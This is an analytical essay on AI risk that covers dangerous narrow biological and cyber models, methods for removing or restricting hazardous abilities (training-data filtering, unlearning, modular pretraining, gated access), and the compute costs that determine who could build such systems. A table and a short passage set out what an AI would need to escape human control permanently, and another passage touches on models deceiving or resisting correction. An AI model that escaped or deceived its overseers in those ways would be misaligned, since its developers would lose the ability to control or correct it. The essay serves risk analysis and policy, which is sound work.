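Later evidence on hacking and biology suggests the link is even weaker. Models with similar factual knowledge can differ greatly in their ability to carry out 32 steps in a row, and people who read the same correct answer can get different results in a laboratory.

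### Narrow models that can do harm

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow AI systems can also be dangerous. The article accepts that losing control of AI would require AGI, but argues that biological weapons and damaging cyberattacks would not. It warns that the first large-scale harms may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in others.

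These examples mix two kinds of system that fall short of AGI. Mythos Preview is a near-general system that reads documents, writes programs and plans long sequences of actions, and its skill at hacking seems to depend on that breadth. A model that can only design proteins is strictly narrow. Biology offers the best evidence that even a strictly narrow system can be dangerous.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example. A small drug company used its software to look for useful medicines and avoid toxic ones. When its researchers checked whether someone could misuse the software, it took less than six hours to propose about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would have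 been as toxic as predicted. But even in this very narrow system, the useful and dangerous abilities were the same, because a program that can recognise toxic molecules in order to avoid them can also recognise them for someone who wants them.

Biological models have since become much larger. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute published in 2025, can generate new DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from organisms across all of life. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each letter, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest version of ESM3, a model of proteins, took about half as much.

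Evo 2's training used a five-hundredth of the computation that Aguirre proposes as a limit for all AI systems. That is about 20 times the European Commission's threshold for presuming that a model is general-purpose, but the presumption doesn't cover models that generate DNA. A 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

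Anyone can download Evo 2, but the Arc Institute left the DNA of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, so the model is less useful for designing those viruses than it might have been. ESM3's developer published only a small version of the model.

Experts disagree more about how capable these models already are than about whether they could be misused. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (US National Academies, 2025) concluded that AI tools could already help to design simple harmful molecules such as toxins, but that no available tool could design a wholly new virus and that the data needed to train one did not exist. Six months later, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) reported that Evo models had been used to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that sixteen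 of these genomes produced working viruses.

This result doesn't contradict the National Academies, because the new viruses resembled a known one with an extremely small genome. They were also harmless to people, and skilled researchers had to choose, make and test them. The result does show that a narrow model can help design a whole virus, not just one of its parts. Designing a much larger genome, or one unlike that of any known virus, would be harder, and one success is not enough to predict how soon models will do it.

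The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, examined 57 of the most advanced tools and placed 13 in its highest category of concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, repeated these findings and added that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

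Such figures measure the potential for misuse, and none of the 13 tools could produce a weapon by itself. A biological model doesn't choose a target, obtain materials or find out why an experiment failed. Its user must know which designs are worth making and have a laboratory to make them in. A narrow model may remove one of the hardest steps for the few people who have both the knowledge and the laboratory.

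### Which dangers need a general system

How general an AI system must be to enable harm therefore depends on how much of the work the user can do. The table lists several kinds of harm and the least general system that might be enough for each.

| Danger | Least general system that might be enough | What people must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a toxin or part of a virus | Narrow biological model | Expertise, a laboratory and tests of the design |
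| Finding flaws in software | Possibly a small model that reads code | Judgement about which flaws matter, and a working attack |
| Taking over a weakly defended network | Near-general agent | An instruction and initial access |
| Guiding a beginner through laboratory work | Near-general model, probably better than those of mid-2025 | Materials and practical skill |
| Doubling the speed of AI research | Near-general agent, better than those of 2026 | Chips and overall priorities |
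| Escaping human control for good | Probably a general agent | Nothing |

The second row is uncertain. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be easier than searching millions of lines of code for it, so this doesn't prove that a small model could have found the flaws.

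Lasting escape is at the other extreme because no person would be there to do what the system couldn't. It would have to obtain computing power, keep its machines running, and deal with the people trying to stop it. Failing at any one of these might end the attempt, so having only some of the necessary abilities might be of little use. This supports the view of Bengio and colleagues that narrow systems are unlikely to escape control.

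A system can do damage while its developers try to control it, even if it can't escape permanently. Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. The company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The models involved were near-general, so developers can't assume that control problems will appear only with AGI.

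Narrow dangers also don't stay separate from general systems, because a general agent can run a biological design model and explain its output, just as it can run AlphaFold for a chemist. The design model then needs no broader abilities, and the user needs less expertise. How much less depends on the practical work that remains. The 2026 trial measured this only for beginners using language models from the previous year.

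## Attempts to remove dangerous abilities and keep the rest

Even if ordinary training produces dangerous abilities along with useful ones, developers can try to remove the dangerous ones or keep them from most users. They can delete text from the training data, suppress an ability in the finished model, train the model so that they can detach part of it later, or leave it whole and restrict who may use it. These methods differ in what legitimate users lose, and researchers have tested most of them only on small models.

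### Leaving text out of the training data

A model can't recall a fact that its training data never contained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how far filtering the training data keeps a model from helping with biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, some on the full data and some on data without documents on related subjects.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for suspicious terms, which a language model had collected from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then assessed the rest by their meaning. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

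Keywords alone are a crude filter for hazardous text. In the final part of the training data, which included more specialist text, keywords flagged 9.4% of documents, but the classifier removed only 5.0%. If the classifier was right, filtering by keywords alone would have removed nearly as many harmless documents as hazardous ones. O'Brien and colleagues still used keywords alone for the main body of the data, which removed 8.4% of documents, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text.

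The researchers measured the effect of filtering with biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, though a method applied after training lowered scores slightly more.

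The researchers found no loss of ability in subjects outside biology, such as law, history and everyday physical reasoning. Any loss probably affects biologists, because a filter that drops one document in twelve based on a few keywords must also drop ordinary work on infectious disease.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were not competitive with others of their size. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a quarter of the European Commission's threshold for presuming that a model is general-purpose.

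O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models on false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would protect better than ignorance. This was not clearly better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess the answers.

Training data for genome models is easier to filter, because a stored genome normally comes with the name of its organism. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. ScienceBlog reports that the model does no better than chance on some tasks involving those viruses, and that the results were "effectively random" when testers tried to make it produce proteins from dangerous viruses.

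The exclusion made Evo 2 less useful for some legitimate research. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), by the risk researchers Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, notes that it also weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, so vaccine researchers can't rely on the model to tell them what a mutation does to a virus. Evo 2 remains useful for cancer research. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that it was over 90% accurate in tests of which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmless.

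Evo 2's training took about 100 times as much computation as one of the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, so filtering the training data works on a large narrow model. But Evo 2 learns only from DNA, while a language model can pick up an excluded fact from a news story, textbook or forum post that the filter missed.

### Suppressing an ability after training

Unlearning is meant for a developer who has already trained her model, when filtering the training data no longer helps. She collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then changes the model's parameters accordingly.

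*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several methods of unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a model. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to make the training text more likely. One unlearning method adjusts them to make the text to be forgotten less likely. This tends to damage unrelated abilities too, so developers usually train on examples of what the model should keep at the same time. Another method pushes the internal signals that hazardous text produces towards random noise. The damage can accumulate if a developer unlearns one subject after another.

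Barez and colleagues think unlearning is better suited to deleting particular data, such as a person's private details, than to controlling what a model can do. A fact may come from a few identifiable documents, whereas an ability draws on many pieces of knowledge from different fields. A model that has lost one piece may be able to rebuild the ability from harmless pieces that remain. Removing a model's knowledge of security flaws may also cause it to miss them in the code it writes for customers.

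*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes a method that aims to remove dangerous abilities without damaging neighbouring skills. The method starts from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share most of their vocabulary, such as a request to attack a program and a request to check that a fix for it works. It runs the harmless requests through the model and records the signals that reach certain layers. It then finds the main directions in which those signals vary, much as principal component analysis does, and permits only changes to the model that have no effect along those directions.

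Suppose a layer receives two numbers. Harmless requests always produce (1, 0), and a related harmful request produces (0.8, 0.6). A change that responds only to the second number leaves the harmless requests as they were and acts on the harmful one through the 0.6. If the harmful request produced (0.99, 0.14), the same change would act on a number less than a quarter as large. If it produced (1, 0), no change of this kind could affect it without affecting the harmless requests too.

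Ronchetti used two versions of the method, one that trains the model further and one that edits its parameters in a single step. In the four models Ronchetti tested, all with three or four billion parameters, the protected directions took up only about 8% of the directions available in the relevant layers. That left plenty of room for changes, but the results were uneven.

| Model | Version | Measure | Before | After |
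|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Further training | Harmful requests answered | 22.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Further training | Harmful requests answered | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Single edit | Score on WMDP cybersecurity questions | 41.1% | 39.1% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | Single edit | Score on WMDP cybersecurity questions | 38.4% | 31.5% |

Accuracy on the matched harmless requests remained at least 99.6% in these tests, but the method was much less reliable at removing the harmful ability. Guessing would score 25% on the cybersecurity questions, and the edit removed about half of Granite's advantage over guessing but only an eighth of Gemma's.

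Further training can sometimes restore an ability that a developer has removed, but teaching a model an ability it never learned is generally harder.

### Confining a field to a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps. A company that wanted to sell virology to hospitals, cybersecurity to banks and neither to the public would have to train a separate model for each. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get all the versions from one training run:

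1. The researchers sort the training text into a large general set and a small set for each sensitive field.
2. In each layer of the network, beside the large block that processes every input, they add a small module for each field.
3. When the model trains on general text, the large block runs and learns. Sometimes a randomly chosen module runs too, so that the block learns to work with or without it.
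4. When the model trains on virology, the large block and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the shared parts of the network learn from it only some of the time. In the main experiment this was half the time.
5. After training, the company switches the virology module off for ordinary users and leaves it on for approved ones.

To measure the effect, the researchers test how well the model predicts text from each field, then find the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted equally well. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as the ordinary model did at the end of training, and a score of 0.6 means it predicts only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through.

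The first experiment used a tiny model of 26 million parameters and a collection of children's stories sorted by topic. With the module for stories about aliens switched on, the model scored 0.99 on those stories, the same as a model trained on filtered data. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model. On general stories it scored 0.94, compared with 0.96 for the filtered model, so the modules reduced general ability slightly more than filtering did. The score on a withheld topic never falls to zero because a model that has learned English can predict much of any story.

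The next model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. It performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much computation to train. The four modules can be turned on or off in any combination, giving 16 versions. Another approach is to train a general model first and then add a small adapter for each field. This did equally well with one adapter but generally got worse when several were active.

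Modules had a clear advantage when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, leaving gaps like those a company might have when sorting billions of documents. Filtering then let much of the sensitive text through, and the filtered models scored 0.85 on the fields meant to be removed, compared with 0.60 for the modular model. The modular model probably did better because a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text, so switching the module off removes that too.

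The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared the versions that kept virology. The modular and filtered models had similar scores at every size, and both fell further behind an ordinary model on the withheld fields as they got larger. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which filtering doesn't prevent. On their account, a larger model has already learned that, so more of its progress comes from specialist text. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they regard the modular model's unusually high virology score at 5 billion parameters as an anomaly.

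This trend slightly eases a worry about every kind of removal, which is that bigger models will work out what their developers left out. It is far from conclusive, because models of this size can't reason much, and the score measures how well they predict the wording of documents. The researchers also didn't test what happens when a company then trains such a model to follow instructions, which might weaken the separation.

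The effect of removing a module also depends on the data used to train it. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while ordinary computer code stayed in the general set. A version without the module would know less about the security literature, but it would still have learned to program.

### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic's customers would not accept a model that couldn't program, so the company has restricted access instead of removing abilities. A developer using this method tests a model and gives trusted users the full version. Everyone else gets the same model with safeguards, such as training to refuse certain requests and separate programs that screen questions and answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards.

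Anthropic had gone further with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public. Trump and colleagues report that about 50 partners had the model at first and used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in software. Anthropic then gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme gives approved developers and government partners access to its models for work on pandemics and biological defence. Access to a narrow model can be restricted too. The public website for AlphaFold 3 blocks predictions of the structures of certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, although the model can still make them.

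If a company restricts access to dangerous abilities instead of removing them, trusted users lose nothing, which no method of removal can guarantee. But legitimate users who aren't on the trusted list may be blocked by mistake. Suppose the company receives a million questions about security a day, 100 of them from attackers, and its screening program blocks 99% of the attackers' questions and 1% of the others. It would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Approving users in advance avoids many of these mistakes, but someone has to decide who qualifies.

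Trump and colleagues worry about that decision. Anthropic could start with large organisations that had their own security teams, but expertise in biology is scattered across hospitals, universities, public laboratories and companies that make DNA to order. Limiting access to a small group would exclude many of the people who could reduce the danger, including scientists in the regions most likely to suffer from an outbreak. It could also protect the developer's business in the name of safety. Trump and colleagues therefore ask for public criteria for starting and ending a restriction, and for independent audits while it is in force.

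It treats restricted access as a way to gain time. While only defenders have a model, they can fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders, so that a wider release later does less harm. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues think 30 days is useful for software but a poor guide to how long biology needs, because checking a biological risk can take weeks or months.

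Restricted access is the only one of the four methods that companies have used on the strongest general models with results anyone can judge. Some large developers say they filter hazardous content from training data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Restricted access leaves the whole dangerous ability in the model, so it protects people only while the safeguards hold, the approved users behave, and nobody else obtains the model.

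### Facts and skills

A developer can keep a fact out of a model by removing the documents that contain it from the training data. This doesn't work for the skill of finding flaws in code, because no set of documents teaches only that skill. A defender's request to find a flaw also draws on the same skill as an attacker's.

Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap heavily, whatever the method. A developer could still make her model worse at attacks by leaving security papers and hacking exercises out of training. But if Mythos Preview's ability to carry out attacks came mostly from ordinary programming, leaving out this material would at best delay the ability.

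Withholding facts from a model also protects less than it seems to, since a capable model can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a test of 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The models trained on filtered data did well, even though they had never learned the subject. They did much worse when the researchers also disrupted the internal signals that hazardous text produces, so combining the methods protects better than filtering alone.

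The researchers point out that a person who can search for a passage doesn't need the model to find it. That argument is fair when the model only repeats what it reads, but weaker for an agent that can find 50 papers, see which of them conflict and apply the result to a particular problem, because few people could do that themselves. Looking things up can also be an advantage, because a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for approved users.

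A model might also infer a missing fact from related ones. Someone who knows enough chemistry can often predict how a reaction will go, but can't deduce a measurement that has to be made in a laboratory. Filtering should therefore stay effective longer for knowledge that comes from experiments than for knowledge that follows from general principles. Filtering experiments so far can't confirm this, because the language models in them were too weak to infer much.

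### The dangers these methods fit

Removal is best suited to knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, because much of it is in identifiable documents or sequences and most customers would never miss it. Those who do need it can get it through restricted access. Withholding it would do little to stop an expert who already has the knowledge and a laboratory, but it could deny a less experienced person advice they need. For narrow models of DNA and proteins, leaving the most dangerous organisms out of the training data looks like the strongest safeguard available, and it mainly hinders people who study those organisms for good reasons.

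The ability to carry out cyberattacks is a poor candidate for removal, because a model that can't find flaws in code is also a worse programmer. Restricting access to the model works better, since defenders can use the head start to repair software before attackers have an equally good model. This benefit lasts only until a rival developer releases a comparable model without the same limits.

None of the methods does much to stop a model from acting against its developers' wishes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on tendencies, because other researchers who filtered toxic text sometimes found their models easier to provoke into harmful answers. A tendency to deceive or resist correction does not depend on a few specialist documents. Barez and colleagues suggest that unlearning could remove what a model knows about how its developers train and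 test it, which would make deception harder to plan. An agent with access to its own working environment might relearn much of this.

Automated AI research is the dangerous ability least suited to removal, because it depends on the programming skills that customers pay for. Restricting access doesn't help either, because the people most likely to use a model for AI research work at the company that built it and have the full version.

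## Who could build a dangerous system

A developer always has the full version of its own model, so the number of organisations able to train a dangerous model matters as much as the rules on who may use it. Gradualists expect that only the richest firms, and perhaps a few governments, will be able to train one. On the threshold view, a small group with one good idea might succeed, and Byrnes thinks the group might need little more than a gaming graphics card.

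### What it costs to train a leading model

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run of any model with a published estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

If an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, Grok 4's training would use about 350 million chip-hours and cost roughly $700 million. It would take 145 days on 100,000 chips.

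Outsiders make these estimates, and some are rough. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, based on Anthropic's comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, speculative. The newest models may have used far more compute than Grok 4 without their developers saying so.

The final training run is also the smaller part of the computing needed to develop a model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and divided its computing that year roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Over a year, a training run the size of Grok 4's would use less than a twentieth of the research half. Epoch estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024,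 and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

Staying near the frontier of AI development has become much more expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Epoch names SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. A slightly older Epoch summary ranked a site in New Carlisle first. Amazon runs that site for Anthropic, and it has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion. Companies can rent data centres like these, but somebody has to pay to build them first. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would probably make nearly $700 billion in AI-related capital investments during the year.

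Money has not yet limited what the biggest developers can build. They are planning data centres that cost far more than they earn in profit, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop them in the near future.

### How many developers are near the front

Epoch has estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. The ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta, because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between AI research and everything else.

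| Developer | H100 equivalents, best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

Fewer than five companies have a claim to the best model. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index and three points behind it on another index. The month before, Google had released Gemini 4 Argon and Meta had released Muse Wonder. Both models had excellent published scores, but Zvi, in *AI #190*, thought it was too early to tell how good they were. Two companies therefore lead, and two or three more are close, depending on how much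 one trusts a company's own tests. SpaceX now rents some of its computing power to two rivals, Anthropic and Google.

Counting models gives a larger number. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, to February 2025. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company may build several of them, but 200 models are unlikely to come from only five companies.

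Many more organisations could get enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. If so, other organisations had at least five million H100 equivalents, enough for 50 clusters of 100,000. Most of those chips were being used for other work. Five large cloud and internet companies controlled about 71% of the world total, so a newcomer would usually have to rent from one of them, and that company could refuse.

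China's position is harder to judge. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 is at least as powerful as the New Carlisle site was in Epoch's summary, Horinger has the equivalent of at least about 50,000 H100s. That is far too little to compete for first place, but enough to build last year's best model by repeating Grok 4's training in ten months.

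### When the same ability gets cheaper

The $700 million cost of reaching Grok 4's level will fall as algorithms become more efficient, because developers will need less compute for the same performance. These gains compound. If efficiency triples every year, a level of ability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today will take a third of that next year and a twenty-seventh after three years.

Published rates differ, and small differences have a large effect after three years. Davidson estimated that software efficiency doubles every year, and Aguirre's figure, from image recognition, is about 2.5. The three faster rates in the table are assumptions, included because language models may well progress faster. The costs assume the same chip and rental price as before.

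| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Compute needed after three years | Cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Davidson's estimate | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $87 million | 5 years |
| 2.5 times | Image recognition | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $44 million | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | Assumption | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $26 million | 18 months |
| 6 times | Assumption | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3.2 million | 67 days |
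| 16 times | Assumption | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | $170,000 | 3.5 days |

At the slower rates, the builder still has to be a well-funded company or a state. At the sixfold rate, a large university department could do it, and at the sixteenfold rate, a few friends with savings could. Cheaper chips would lower each cost by another factor of 2.3 if operations per dollar double every two and a half years, as in Davidson's model.

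There may be no single rate at which training becomes more efficient. Epoch finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the level. That is the price of using a model, not training one, and its fall partly reflects cheaper hardware. But the hundredfold spread is a reason not to apply one average to every ability. A small model may also match an older, larger one on the tests researchers use to measure efficiency and still be worse at the long, untidy tasks it would have to do well to be dangerous.

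Another reason to doubt the bottom rows is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) points out that two neural network designs, the transformer and the older LSTM, have different curves relating compute to performance, so the advantage of one over the other need not be a fixed multiple. Suppose an improvement cuts the compute needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run a hundredfold, for a 10²⁴ run tenfold, and for a 10²³ run only threefold. Three such improvements would bring a 10²⁶ run down to 10²⁴, then 10²³, then about 3 × 10²². Someone who had measured the first and assumed the rest would be the same would have predicted 10²⁰, which is 300 times too low.

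Part of the apparent gain is also borrowed, because developers often distil small models from large ones that somebody has already paid for.

### Being first and coming later

Efficiency gains help the leading developers as much as smaller groups. Suppose a small group can spend $700,000 while the leader spends $700 million, and both know the same methods. The group reaches the leader's present level once efficiency has risen a thousandfold, which takes 6.3 years if it rises threefold a year, 3.9 years at sixfold and 2.5 years at sixteenfold. Meanwhile, if training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest will be 125 times as large after three years, and its developer will have the better methods too.

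Progress that everyone shares lets small groups reach a capability after the leaders do, but not before them. To get there first, a small group needs a method the leaders don't have. If the group has a thousandth of their money, its method has to be about a thousand times as efficient as theirs.

Byrnes expects an even larger reduction in the computation needed. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, roughly 160,000 times fewer than Grok 4's training used. Ordinary progress would take eleven years to achieve that reduction if the computation needed fell threefold a year, and a little over four years if it fell sixteenfold. His brain-like method would have to achieve it more or less at once, and also reach a higher level of ability. Nothing in the record of language models suggests that one idea could achieve so large a reduction, though he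 would reply that their record is irrelevant to a different kind of learning.

Later developers have an easier job in nearly every respect. They know the system can be built, and they can hire people who helped build it, read published or leaked details, and skip most of the experiments that failed. Suppose the first developer spent $3 billion on experiments and $700 million on the final training run. A follower who repeated only a tenth of the experiments would spend $1 billion at the same efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, that falls to about $37 million after three years, a hundredth of what the first developer paid. A follower who can download or steal the finished model pays even less.

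So the two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Only giant firms could be able to build the first dangerous system, and hundreds of organisations could still be able to build a similar one a few years later. How much the delay helps depends on how people use it. A system able to cause mass harm is still dangerous when better ones exist, but defenders may have the better ones by then.

### Laboratories with no product

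If a small group does find a decisive method, it will probably be one like Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two colleagues in June 2024, and investors soon funded its research. Singh, citing The Economist in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts the total at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. SSI said it would release no product before it had superintelligence, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

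Sutskever has described his method only in outline. He told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's. In a November 2025 interview, summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said AI was returning to an age of research. He thought more data and computing power would still bring progress, but probably no more leaps like those of the previous decade. In his view, a basic fault of current models is that they generalise much worse than people do.

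Outsiders have no evidence to test this against. SSI published no research in its first two years, and The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that even investors have seen little of its work. In August 2026 one investor, Gavin Baker, said that the company would release its first model within weeks. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that the model can change its own parameters as it reads. If so, it would have the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked, which would be important. By early December the press had reported no release.

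The size of the investment is weak evidence that the method works. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* argues that Nvidia would not have invested so much unless it was reasonably sure the research was promising. But Nvidia sells chips, and Globes expects SSI to return the money to Nvidia by buying them. The venture firm Leonis Capital, in a report published in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), compares the pricing of such companies to an auction of researchers who have left the big laboratories. Without results to assess, investors look at who the founder is and who has agreed to join.

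Leonis counts 119 "neolabs" like SSI, which together have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, mostly without any revenue. The Economist's narrower count has 29 companies that raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% of them had something to sell. The average in both counts is about $790 million per company.

Several companies are looking for the kind of savings a small group would need to build a dangerous system. Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion to find ways to train models with less data and computing power, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun set up after leaving Meta, raised a similar amount for designs that learn about the physical world and do not rely on predicting text.

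Discovery Loop, founded in August 2026 by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, aims to have AI agents do the research themselves. Inc. Russia reports that it raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, when it had 43 staff. Dean says that its agents have completed more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement to its models and systems, and that by some measures its staff are at least ten times as productive as those at the team's previous employers. These are a founder's claims about his own company, and there is no evidence yet that its system can produce a stronger generation of models unaided. If it could, a few dozen people might do the work of thousands, although they would still have to pay for the chips.

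The neolabs show that a developer can raise billions without selling a near-general system, so a lack of customers would not by itself stop somebody from building a complete one. Yudkowsky imagined one group spending $1 billion on a secret path, a sum that is now almost routine.

Revenue still matters. Investors fund these companies largely because OpenAI and Anthropic have shown how much a successful model can earn, and much of the money comes from firms such as Nvidia and Alphabet that the AI boom has made richer. If incomplete systems had never sold, these companies might have raised far less. The sums are also small compared with what the leaders spend. SSI's $8 billion would pay for about eleven training runs the size of Grok 4's, but it would last ten weeks at Anthropic's recent rate of spending on computing. A company like this can afford one very large attempt at a frontier model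 but not as many experiments as the leaders run, so it has to be right about something they have wrong.

A group with $8 billion is also a large operation, even if it has only 50 people. It needs chips from Google or Nvidia, and a government that wanted to watch it could find it easily. None of these companies is evidence that there will be tens of thousands of capable groups, as Byrnes foresees.

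The number of teams searching gives some support to Christiano's view. With more than a hundred well-paid teams at work, a valuable method is less likely to stay hidden until one lucky group finds it, and several teams are more likely to reach similar ideas within a year or two. But more searching also makes it more likely that some team will find such a method soon, if one exists, which no team has yet shown publicly.

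### Narrow models cost far less

The narrow biological models cost much less to train. Evo 2, the DNA model, took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $2.8 million on the assumptions used for Grok 4. ESM3, the protein model, would cost half that. Salaries, failed experiments and data preparation would raise the total, perhaps to several times as much. Many universities and drug companies could still afford it. A non-profit paid for Evo 2, and a small company owned the software that generated designs for toxic molecules.

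The cost of computing would prevent very few serious organisations from building a dangerous model of this type, so it does little to separate giant firms from small groups. Expertise and laboratories are still scarce, and a more efficient training method does not provide them.

A model with a narrow purpose can still be expensive to build. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Its name suggests that OpenAI adapted it from the general GPT-6. If so, most of its cost was in building GPT-6. For example, if the general model cost $700 million to train and adapting it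 cost another 1%, a firm would pay $7 million for the specialised model if it already had the general one, or $707 million if it started from nothing.

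## How easily a dangerous system could be copied

A firm that starts from someone else's general model avoids most of the cost of building one. It could copy the idea behind the model, the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), its behaviour, or the whole operation that built it, made up of data, chips and staff.

| What the copier takes | What it gains | What it still has to do |
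|---|---|---|
| An idea | Knowledge that a method works, and perhaps roughly how | Work out the details, collect data and pay for training |
| Weights | The finished model, to run and alter as it likes | Find chips to run the model, and learn separately how to build the next one |
| Behaviour | Examples that pass on part of the model's skill | Build a good model of its own and train it further |
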